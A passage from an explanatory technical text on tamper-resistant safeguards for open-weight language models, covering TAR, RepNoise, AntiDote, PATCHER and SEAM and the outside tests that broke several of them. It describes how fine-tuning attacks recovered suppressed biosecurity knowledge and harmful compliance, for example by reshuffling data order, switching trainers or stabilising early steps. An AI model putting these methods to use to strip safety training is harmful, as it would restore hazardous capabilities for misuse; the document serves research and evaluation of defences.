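MLAC had blocked one task in a language model with about four million weights. In August 2024, Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues tried a similar approach on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion weights. They described their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In one set of experiments they tried to keep the model from answering expert-level questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and in another they tried to keep it refusing harmful requests.

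Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an adversary who can fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps but can't use a significant fraction of the computation used to train the original model. The safeguard succeeds if the model still fails at the blocked task after such fine-tuning, provided it was useful for other things when its developer released it. Comparing fine-tuning with training from random weights is no longer a useful test at this scale. Even if a safeguard made fine-tuning take many times more computation, it would still take far less than training a model like Llama from scratch.

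### Scrambling the hazardous text

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that needn't resist fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, the safeguard is called Random Mapping. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Random Mapping assigns each token a fixed random list and trains the model so that, on hazardous text, the token's activations in every layer line up with that list. The loss is 1 − |c|, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. At the same time, the model trains on harmless text in the usual way so that it still works on such text.

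In the paper's first version, Random Mapping alone reduced accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it back to 59.4% on average, so most of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

The team described Random Mapping as important for what follows, and the results in the paper's first version supported this. After the attacks, the finished model scored 31.3% with Random Mapping and 46.9% without it. In the revised version of February 2025, the scores are 35.2% with it and 35.5% without it. On these later figures, practically all the resistance comes from the outer loop.

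### Sixty-four simulated steps

The outer loop changes the starting weights θ to minimise

λ₁·L_resist(θ′) + λ₂·L_keep(θ)

where θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_resist is low if the safeguard is still working at θ′. L_keep is the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text, plus a penalty that grows as the model's activations on that text drift from what they were just after Random Mapping. The two factors λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance, and for biosecurity they were 4 and 1. In the revised figures, raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered general knowledge from 62.5% to 54.7%.

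To compute the exact gradient of L_resist, TAR would have to differentiate through all 64 steps of the attack. Merely storing 64 intermediate copies of the weights, at two bytes per weight, would take about a terabyte, while the eight graphics processors the team used hold 640 gigabytes between them. TAR therefore writes the attacked weights as

θ′ = θ + δ

and treats δ, the total change that the attack made, as if it did not depend on θ. The gradient for θ is then just the gradient of L_resist at θ′. In other words, TAR measures the slopes at the attacked weights and applies them to the starting weights.

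This first-order shortcut is crude when the attack is long. With a single weight, each step of the attack multiplies any shift in the starting weight by 1 − αs, where s is the curvature and α is the attacker's learning rate. If αs is 0.1, about 0.1% of the shift is left after 64 steps, but TAR computes its outer step as if all of it remained. With many weights, the attack shrinks shifts much faster in directions of high curvature than in directions of low curvature, so the shortcut can get the direction of the outer step wrong as well as its size.

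*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which presents a later defence called PATCHER, gives an upper bound on this kind of error for small learning rates. The bound rises with the length of the real attack, the number of steps by which it exceeds the simulated one, and the curvature of the attacker's loss. Simulating a longer attack reduces the gap in steps but not the curvature. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect TAR to withstand attacks many times longer than those it simulates, so any evidence that it can must come from experiments.

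TAR also saves computation by using each simulated attack many times. A 64-step run passes through the weights that a one-step attack, a two-step attack, and so on would have produced, so it can stand in for 64 attacks of different lengths. Simulating them separately would take 2,080 steps. TAR measures L_resist at only some of these points, for example after every fourth step, and adds up the gradients. It uses the same batch of text for every measurement in a run to reduce noise, and the simulated attacker never trains on that text. The 64 attacks are far from independent, since they share a path and most of their data. For variety, TAR draws the attacker for each run from a set of six. In the biosecurity experiment, it ran 750 outer cycles, or about 48,000 simulated steps.

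### Why TAR maximizes entropy

Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious choice for L_resist, which is the attacker's loss with a minus sign, as in MLAC. That loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The outer loop disrupted only the attacker's first few steps. The attacker's loss began very high but soon dropped and stayed low, even though Tamirisa's team had capped the loss to avoid the kind of instability that SOPHON's developers also ran into.

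Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens, worked better. It is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, summed over the 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, and reaches its maximum of about 11.76 when every token is equally likely. An attacker can't bring cross-entropy close to zero while entropy stays near this maximum, because low cross-entropy requires a high probability on one token. By the end of the 750 cycles, entropy was high at every step of the simulated attack.

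The team says it wanted to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value, not just raise its starting point. It doesn't prove that maximizing entropy does this, but an example suggests why maximizing entropy and maximizing cross-entropy might produce different models. Suppose a model gives one wrong token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all the others. Its cross-entropy is about 16.4, worse than the 11.76 of a uniform guess. An outer loop that maximizes cross-entropy would reward this model, and would count it as a complete success even with the cap of 11.76 that the team used when adapting MLAC. But the model may need only a small correction, like the classifier with swapped labels that MLAC's calibration guards against. Maximizing entropy wouldn't reward this model, because its entropy is only 0.17. Entropy is highest when every token has the same probability,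 which is also the target of SOPHON's option of giving every label the same probability.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

The team measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions test expert knowledge related to dangerous information rather than the information itself, on the assumption that a model without the related knowledge will lack the dangerous kind too. The team measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, leaving out subjects close to the blocked one. They built a separate protected model for each field and averaged the results over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two fields.

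| Blocked field | Undefended | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The TAR figures in the table come from the revised paper, which corrected some of the original claims. The results were a large advance at the time. In the paper's first version, models whose biosecurity knowledge had been suppressed by four other methods scored between 57% and 60% after the attacks. Independent tests later found TAR's resistance much less durable than the averages in the table suggest.

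The biosecurity safeguard substantially lowered the model's accuracy in subjects that TAR was supposed to leave alone. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU as well, so the undefended model scored 42.3 points above chance and the protected one 29.7, a loss of about 30% of that margin. A low biosecurity score after attacks means little without this comparison. The adapted SOPHON ended at 28.3% on biosecurity, better than TAR, but its general knowledge score was already down to 27.2% before any attack.

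An average over attacks is also a generous measure, because an adversary needs only one that works. Even if two of the 26 biosecurity attacks had restored the full 70.5%, the average would be 35.2% as long as the other 24 averaged about 32%. The choice of attacks probably helped TAR too. The team chose many of them early on and added others that broke an intermediate version of the method, so the final version was developed partly against the attacks used to test it.

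### Results on refusals

Llama already refuses most harmful requests, so here the team skipped Random Mapping and tried to make those refusals survive fine-tuning. The simulated attacker trains on harmful answers. For L_resist, TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. This loss is low if the model still prefers a refusal to the harmful answer after the simulated attack.

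After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama. Before any fine-tuning, TAR had raised the success rate of such prompts from 14.7% to 31.4% and lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The outer loop met its objective, and by the end of 100 cycles the model preferred refusals almost every time at every step of the simulated attacks. But the real attacks used other data and ran for longer, and a model that prefers a given refusal to a given harmful answer may not write a refusal itself. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, a survey of fifteen such defences, point out that TAR's refusal objective doesn't necessarily flatten the loss on harmful answers. Tamirisa and colleagues concede this too. Gradient descent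 may therefore have been able to reach harmful answers all along, so the weaker result is not very surprising.

### The loss plateau

The strongest evidence that TAR had produced unusual weights is a loss curve in the first version of the paper. The team fine-tuned the biosecurity model for 1,000 steps on hazardous biology texts not used in TAR's outer loop. The attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7. On a model protected by an earlier unlearning method, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to lower the loss to the range where the suppressed knowledge usually returns.

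A cross-entropy of 7 corresponds to a probability of about one in 1,100 for the right token, compared with one in 128,256 for a uniform guess. So the attack made some progress before it stalled, but an ordinary language model does much better. The loss stayed flat for the remaining 800 or so steps, more than twelve times the length of a simulated attack. MLAC and SOPHON had also withstood attacks much longer than the simulated ones, but on models less than a hundredth of the size.

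The team repeated the experiment with inner loops that simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. The loss plateau tended to be higher and last longer with more steps, and with shorter simulations the loss eventually dropped. We would expect this pattern if the outer loop finds a stretch of weight space that is flat for a limited distance. It also suggests that the plateau at 64 steps would end with enough fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues found that further training usually eroded resistance in six defences other than TAR.

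Lengthening TAR's simulation soon makes training require a lot of computation, because TAR runs a fresh attack for every outer step. With 300 simulated steps per attack, 750 outer steps would require 225,000 simulated steps. PATCHER instead keeps δ, the change made by one simulated attack, and for the next 1,000 steps trains the model to behave safely with that same δ added to its weights. It needs only 15 attacks of 300 steps, a total of 4,500. PATCHER's developers found that resistance improved quickly as they increased the simulation from 50 steps to 300, and more slowly beyond that. They suspect that the real attack eventually diverges from the simulated one, however long the simulation is, because the two use different data.

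A flat loss curve could mean that the attacked model is intact but has learned nothing, or that fine-tuning has damaged it. The revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the model's general ability was low after the attacks that the safeguard withstood. A badly damaged model will score near chance on biosecurity questions and everything else. This may suit a developer, because the attacker gets nothing useful. But it makes the low scores in the table weaker evidence that the model resists fine-tuning on one subject in particular, and the loss curve can't show whether the knowledge was gone or was still in the weights where gradient descent couldn't reach it.

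### Harmless fine-tuning and unfamiliar attacks

Unlike Henderson and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether a protected model could still learn a third, harmless task. In the first version of their paper, they fine-tuned two protected models on economics texts and tested them on economics questions. The model with the biosecurity safeguard improved from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its score on biosecurity questions stayed at 24.0%. The model with the cybersecurity safeguard improved from 56.8% to 62.2%, and its score on cybersecurity questions rose only from 26.3% to 27.5%.

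The gain in economics is the best evidence in the paper for selectivity. Pope's network could not have learned any economics, because of its dead layer. But the test used a much lower learning rate than most of the attacks, so it doesn't show that the model would survive harmless fine-tuning at the rates where hazardous fine-tuning failed. The team also gives no figure for an unprotected model trained on the same texts. TAR had lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 12 points, and some of the gain in economics may be a recovery of what it had lost.

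Resistance carried over to longer attacks much better than to different kinds of attack. In the first version, TAR failed against two attacks that used a kind of fine-tuning the outer loop had never simulated. In an earlier prototype, one type of attack missing from the simulations raised accuracy on biosecurity questions to 63.9%. When the team added a 64-step version of it to the outer loop, the full-length attack reached only 24.7%. The average over all attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%, so the extra simulation also helped against some of the others.

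Tamirisa and colleagues conclude from this that future work could patch the remaining weakness in the same way. The improvement is impressive, but a difference of almost 40 points from one missing attack type could also mean that the outer loop had found weights that resist only the attacks it simulated, rather than fine-tuning in general. A developer can add attacks to the simulation only before releasing the weights.

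### AntiDote and its learned attacker

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) replaces simulated fine-tuning with an attacker that is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the protected model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a patch that is added to the model's weights. To keep the patch small, it outputs two thin matrices whose product is the patch. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for a full patch.

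Training alternates between the hypernetwork and the model. The hypernetwork first learns to produce patches that make the model prefer harmful answers to safe ones. Then the hypernetwork is frozen, and the model learns to prefer the safe answers even with the patch in place. The model's ordinary abilities are trained separately, with the patch removed. Because each patch is the output of a network rather than the result of a long training run, Sanyal and colleagues can compute exact gradients and don't need TAR's first-order approximation.

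The AntiDote paper reports tests on ten models with between 0.6 and 27 billion weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, 5.9% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe after a fine-tuning attack with AntiDote, against 28.5% with TAR and 38.1% with ordinary safety training. Booster, a defence that simulates a single harmful step, came closest at 8.8%. Booster had a slightly lower rate of unsafe answers than AntiDote on one of the ten models (9.6% against 9.8%), and also a lower rate when the attack included training on school mathematics problems (6.5% against 8.8%).

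The attack in these tests seems to have been fairly mild, since it achieved only 38.1% against a model with no special protection. The results are also weaker evidence than TAR's about gradient-resistant weights. AntiDote never simulates gradient descent, so it looks for weights at which the model still refuses after certain displacements, whatever the gradients there. Sanyal and colleagues report how often the fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers, but not whether the attacker's loss had stalled.

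## How the resistance fared when others tested it

When TAR appeared in August 2024, only its developers had tested it. In December, a group from Princeton and Google re-tested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024). The paper's last author, Peter Henderson, had led the work on self-destructing models, so the group had no reason to want such defences to fail. The group kept to each defence's threat model, meaning what its developers assumed an attacker could do. Both sets of developers had assumed an attacker who fine-tunes the model, so the group did not test other ways of altering weights.

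The group compares this with the rating of safes. A TL-15 label certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The label is still accurate if explosives open the safe, but it is wrong if those tools open it in five minutes. Qi and colleagues were looking for the second kind of failure.

### RepNoise

Domenic Rosati and colleagues developed Representation Noising, or RepNoise. It trains the model until its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise in every layer, without using an outer loop or simulating fine-tuning. If the activations carry no information about harmful text, an attacker's fine-tuning should have little to build on. Random Mapping, the first stage of TAR, uses a similar idea.

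Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an earlier chat model from Meta. They reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defence. TAR's developers got a much worse result when they tested RepNoise in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 74.5% of the time against the RepNoise model after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for a Llama 3 model that had only ordinary refusal training. The comparison is rough because the two models had different starting points.

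Testing RepNoise alongside TAR is useful because RepNoise lacks the outer loop. When both defences fail in the same way, the outer loop can't be the only reason.

### Five ways to overrate a defence

The original RepNoise code used the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order, so each attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates in the original main test, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

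TAR's results varied just as much. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks on the biosecurity model failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When the Princeton and Google group ran each attack five times, each raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to that of the original Llama model. The developers' figures fell within the range of the five runs, so their results were real. Depending on the order of the data, the same attack could leave accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing or restore it almost to the original level.

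The worst of several runs matters most for a safeguard that has to stop a determined attacker, because a single run can be misleading. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, a developer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail and may count that as a success for the defence. An attacker who tries it five times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The results also depended on the trainer, the program that feeds data to the model and updates its weights. The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own. With a widely used standard trainer and the same nominal settings, attacks on RepNoise succeeded more consistently and made the protected model as harmful as the unprotected one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable. The two trainers used against RepNoise differed in small ways, such as which tokens counted towards the loss, so the attacks were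 slightly different. But this does little to show that RepNoise is secure, because an attacker would probably use the standard trainer anyway.

Small changes in the attack's configuration had a similar effect. One of TAR's original attacks gave very inconsistent results and sometimes failed, but after a slight modification it succeeded consistently and recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR's developers had tested 28 configurations in the first version of their paper, but 20 of these were variations of one approach on one collection of texts. Only two used the kind of fine-tuning that both teams found could get past TAR, and these would count for just 7% of an average over all 28.

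Qi and colleagues also found that a TAR model could show more of its biosecurity knowledge without any fine-tuning. The standard multiple-choice test takes the model's answer to be whichever of the four letters it ranks highest as its next token. On this test, the first TAR model that its developers released scored about 25% on biosecurity. When Qi and colleagues changed the prompt format and had either GPT-4o or human readers pick the answer out of the model's full reply, accuracy rose above 45%. The model had kept more of the knowledge than the standard test showed, though it had lost much of its ability to name the right letter.

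Finally, the original evaluation missed serious side effects. The table compares the original Llama with the two TAR models the developers released, one after the other. All figures are percentages measured before any attack. In the last two rows, lower is better.

| Test | Original Llama | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
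| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

TAR lowers scores by about ten points on MMLU, the test its developers used to measure general ability, but by about 70 points on school mathematics. The TAR models often produced nonsense when they had to write at length, which mathematics problems require and MMLU's single-letter answers do not. TAR also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests on other subjects, perhaps because it overwrote some of Llama's earlier refusal training.

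These figures weaken the case that TAR's resistance was selective. The best evidence for selectivity was that a protected model could still improve on economics questions, but those were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the test that showed the least damage.

Changing the prompt format no longer recovered the second release's knowledge, but this release did worse on harmless biology. The testers wrote 100 questions such as "What is microbiology?" and measured the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity measures how hard text is for a model to predict, and a score of 4 means that predicting each token was on average as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely ones. The original Llama's answers scored 3.8 and the first TAR model's scored 5.0. The second TAR model's answers scored 16.4, and many of them were garbled.

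### Why the loss had stayed high

The plateau in the attacker's loss was the best sign that TAR had found weights from which gradient descent makes no progress. Qi and colleagues examined attacks that TAR had withstood and found that the gradients were enormous in the first few steps, while the loss shot up. They suspect that these gradients caused huge updates that broke the model before it had learned anything. When they kept the first steps stable, the spike in the loss largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. The model also regained most of its accuracy on biosecurity questions, which it hadn't been trained on, so it had done more than memorize the training text.

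The two-weight network with a steep starting point behaves in much the same way, diverging at one learning rate and reaching the exact answer at a lower one. On this reading, the plateau reflects the loss surface where the model ended up after the first few steps, rather than the surface around the weights that TAR's developers released. That would also explain why the developers found low general ability after the attacks that TAR withstood. The evidence is good but incomplete, because large gradients and a broken model can occur together without the first causing the second. Nobody in this exchange checked, for example, how far the early updates moved the weights.

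Training runs that started from TAR's weights failed far more often than they would have from an ordinary model's weights. But whether a run failed depended on how the attacker trained, so the weights resisted only certain versions of gradient descent.

Both defences also turned out to have hidden knowledge in the weights instead of removing it. If a model has lost some knowledge, training it on text without that knowledge can't bring it back. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and TAR's biosecurity accuracy largely returned after training on text that should not have contained the removed knowledge.

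Actually removing information from a model's weights wouldn't guarantee resistance to fine-tuning either, as the title of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states. A freshly initialized network contains no information about a task but can usually learn it.

### How TAR's developers corrected their claims

The first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, with tests of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version of February 2025 claims resistance to hundreds of steps. An appendix explains two faults that the developers found in their own work.

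One problem was that a collection of the harmless texts TAR uses to preserve the model's other abilities contained a significant amount of material on the blocked subject. The outer loop therefore trained the model both to keep and to suppress some of the same knowledge. This explains why the first release revealed more knowledge when the prompt format changed. The developers cleaned the collection and trained new models with the same method and settings, and the new models did not have this weakness.

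The other fault was in the order of the data. In every fine-tuning run, simulated or real, the software shuffles the training examples into an order that depends on a number called the seed. The developers had set different seeds, but standard software replaced them with a default. As a result, the final tests used only orders that had already appeared in the outer loop's simulated attacks. The developers investigated after Qi and colleagues found that the results varied from run to run. After fixing the fault, the developers saw the same variation at 1,000 steps.

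The safeguard looked solid for 1,000 steps when the data was shuffled in familiar orders, but became unreliable in unfamiliar ones. Shuffling order seems like an irrelevant detail of an attack, and a human attacker wouldn't think of it as a choice. This makes the result an unusually clear case of an outer loop fitting its resistance to the attacks it simulated.

Some resistance survived the correction. In five repeated attacks of 1,000 steps, each with a different data order, the loss stayed on its plateau for the first 500 steps and then became variable. Nearly all the other attacks the developers tried were also consistent for 500 steps, which is still about eight times the 64 steps that TAR had simulated. In the revised paper, they made 500 steps the default attack length and averaged each result over three seeds. Average biosecurity accuracy after attacks rose by only about four points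 between versions, but the attacks in the later version were generally shorter.

The revised paper also acknowledges a drawback for ordinary users. Because a protected model tends to lose its general ability when an attack fails, anyone fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose has to make sure that the data contains no text on the blocked subject. TAR's developers had themselves failed to keep such text out of a supposedly harmless collection.

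### Two standardized tests in 2026

Qi and colleagues had asked for standardized tests, and two appeared in 2026. They measure different things and reach different-looking verdicts on TAR.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, followed models throughout fine-tuning instead of comparing only the beginning and the end. A model that holds out for 400 steps before it fails is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, though both may finish with the same score. At each checkpoint, TamperTest calculates

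S(t) · C(t)

where S, for safety, is the share of biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong after t steps, and C, for capability, is its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall score, called the tamper resistance integral, adds up this product over the whole run. Multiplying at each step matters. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of a run, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the second half. Both averages are 0.5, and multiplying them would give 0.25, but the model was never safe and capable at once. The integral gives it zero.

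The two researchers tested eleven models for 500 steps, and TAR came last. Its safety over the run was very high, at 0.917, but its capability was only 0.144. Its overall score was 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in the text, while an unprotected Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 0.316.

A model that answered four-option questions at random would have a safety of 0.75, a capability of 0.25 and a combined score of about 0.19. TAR's combined score was lower. Its safety of 0.917 means that it got only about 8% of the biosecurity questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, most likely because it often failed to give a valid answer. In this outside test, hazardous knowledge did stay inaccessible for 500 steps, as TAR's developers now claim, but the model had also become useless for almost everything else.

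However, a model that never knew much biology can score well on the integral without having resisted anything. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special protection, came first with 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per test, which gives each accuracy figure a margin of error of up to ten points. The ranking of models with similar scores therefore means little, but TAR was far enough behind most of the other models for its low place to be credible.

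In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied refusals rather than hazardous knowledge. They tested 21 models with nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, they searched through 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by more than 10%. This search avoids the weakness of averages over fixed attacks. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and on how specific and convincing its answer is.

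All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack. The researchers tested TAR using weights that its developers had released, and its highest harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. But before any attack, TAR had lowered the score for general ability from about 0.45 to 0.18. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and incorrect answers accounted for the rest. Since the harmfulness score takes quality into account, part of TAR's advantage may be that a damaged model writes worse answers.

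Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences into three models themselves. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Booster, which simulates a single harmful step, and a defence that makes the model degrade under harmful fine-tuning both ended within 0.04 of the unprotected model's average harmfulness on the two models for which the paper gives this comparison. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' general ability to below 0.1, yet average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

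These tests used new implementations of the defences with their recommended settings, and the original developers might have got better results. The researchers partly allowed for this by tuning the settings of Booster and of another implementation of TAR. Tuning made almost no difference against full-strength attacks, and harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or more. The tuned defences did help against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps with few harmful examples. Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another, and TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on a third. This is consistent with Booster's good results in the AntiDote paper, where the attack also seems to have been mild.

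Both standardized tests mainly used fine-tuning to attack the defences, most of which were designed to resist it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that such defences can also fail against methods that use no gradients.

### Several hundred steps

In a broad survey of open-weight models, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. The best result they know of that second parties have confirmed is resistance to "only around several hundred steps". One step usually uses several examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. They add that methods that resist for longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

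This estimate rests on tests such as the one by Qi and colleagues, and Stephen Casper also co-wrote TamperBench, so it isn't independent evidence. But Henderson co-wrote the survey, as did Dan Hendrycks, who advised the TAR project, so people who developed these defences share its conclusion.

Even a defence that withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps might not be enough. Some models trained without data on a hazardous subject have come closer to that level of resistance, but Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether any method can make tampering hard enough to matter in practice.

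The table sets the developers' first claims beside the outcomes when other people tested the defences.

| Defence | Resistance first claimed | Outcome in tests by others | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Small model no easier to fine-tune on the blocked task than random weights, in runs of up to 1,000 steps | Version adapted to a large language model gave uneven resistance and reduced general ability | TAR's developers |
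| SOPHON | Fine-tuning takes about as many resources as training from scratch, or more | Accuracy on blocked images rose from 24.8% to as much as 72.9% | Hong and colleagues |
| RepNoise | Over 90% of harmful questions refused after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples | About as harmful as the unprotected model in the worst runs | Qi and colleagues |
| TAR | Up to 5,000 steps, later revised to hundreds | Most of the blocked knowledge returned in attacks of 1,000 steps | Qi and colleagues |
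| TAR | As above | Blocked knowledge stayed inaccessible for 500 steps, but general ability collapsed | Dahlgren and Muhamed |
| Booster | Designed for weaker attacks | Little effect on strong attacks, mixed success against a weakened one | Hossain and colleagues |
| AntiDote | 5.9% unsafe answers after fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model | No outside test found | – |
| PATCHER | Resistance improves as the simulated attack grows to 300 steps | No outside test found | – |

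Outsiders have tested five of these seven defences, and none of the five withstood full-strength fine-tuning while keeping the model useful. The result for MLAC is the least certain, because TAR's developers had to adapt it to a much larger model and a different task. MLAC's original result on BERT-tiny may well be sound. AntiDote and PATCHER have no recorded failures, but that doesn't show they are stronger than the others, since TAR had none in August 2024 either.

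## Models built to collapse under harmful fine-tuning

The defences described so far try to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. Several designs published since 2025 allow it but prepare the model so that learning to give harmful answers also ruins its general ability. An attacker who trains away the refusals should end up with a model too damaged to be useful, even for harmful tasks.

This is fail-hard protection, in which tampering makes the protected thing useless, so the tamperer gains nothing. For example, a card payment terminal stores the secret keys for encrypting PINs in a memory chip, and opening the case trips a switch that erases them. The case needn't be very strong, because a thief who opens it finds no keys and a terminal that no longer works.

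An attacker who ruins one copy of a published model can go back to the original file and try again. A collapse design therefore has to ensure that every attack is either too weak to make the model harmful or strong enough to wreck it.

### How SEAM ties harmful learning to general ability

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced a method called SEAM. The paper took the idea of self-destruction from Henderson and colleagues, whose method, MLAC, blocked a task without destroying anything.

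SEAM compares two gradients at the same weights. One, g_a, is the gradient of the loss on harmful questions with harmful answers, which is the direction an attacker's training would use. The other, g_b, is the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions with good answers. The self-destruct term is the cosine of the angle between them:

L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖‖g_b‖)

The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. SEAM minimises this similarity, which pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions.

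An attacker's step moves the weights by −ηg_a. A small step changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about −η(g_a · g_b), which is positive when the cosine between the two gradients is negative. If both gradients have length 1, the cosine is −0.5 and the learning rate η is 0.1, each step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.05. With a cosine of +0.5, the same step would lower it by about 0.05, so harmful training would slightly improve the model's general ability.

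A few steps of harmful fine-tuning might not damage the model enough, so SEAM adds an unlearning term that raises the loss on harmful answers. The attacker then starts further from the goal and needs more steps, each of which does some harm to the model's ordinary abilities. SEAM takes the logarithm of this loss because the unlearning could otherwise wreck the model before anyone attacked it. The logarithm divides the loss's gradient by the loss itself, so the gradient is scaled to a tenth at a loss of 10 and left unchanged at a loss of 1.

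A third term trains the model to answer the harmful questions with refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is also what preserves the model's general ability. Wang and colleagues found that it did so better than training on ordinary text, and that without it the model scored close to chance even before an attack. The full loss is

L = L_unlearn + αL_refuse + βL_sd

with α = 1 and β = 0.01.

SEAM sets the two gradients against each other only at the model's current weights, whereas MLAC and TAR simulate a fine-tuning run. Its formula doesn't guarantee that the gradients will stay opposed once an attacker has taken a few steps, so only experiments can show whether they do.

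### Approximating the second-order term

To minimise L_sd, gradient descent has to know how the two gradients turn as the weights change. That information is in the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. For a model with seven billion weights, the table would have about 49 billion billion entries. SEAM never computes it, because it needs only the product of the Hessian H with particular vectors v. It estimates each product from the change in the gradient over a short step of size ε:

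Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

For example, if a model has one weight w and its loss is w⁴/4, the gradient is w³ and the second derivative at w = 1 is 3. The estimate is 3.003 with ε = 0.001 and 3.31 with ε = 0.1.

Applied to the cosine, this gives

∇L_sd ≈ (1/ε)·{ [g_b(θ + ε(ḡ_a − cḡ_b)) − g_b(θ)] / ‖g_b‖ + [g_a(θ + ε(ḡ_b − cḡ_a)) − g_a(θ)] / ‖g_a‖ }

where ḡ_a and ḡ_b are the two gradients scaled to length 1 and c is their cosine. Each training step thus needs four gradients for this term, two at the current weights and two at slightly shifted ones.

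Wang and colleagues prove that the main part of the error is proportional to ε, as in the one-weight example. But if ε is too small, the difference between two almost equal gradients is lost to rounding errors. They settled on 0.001. Values of 0.000001, or of 0.01 and above, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the collapse. The self-destruct term roughly tripled SEAM's training time, but a developer only has to train the model this way once.

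### Weak and strong attacks

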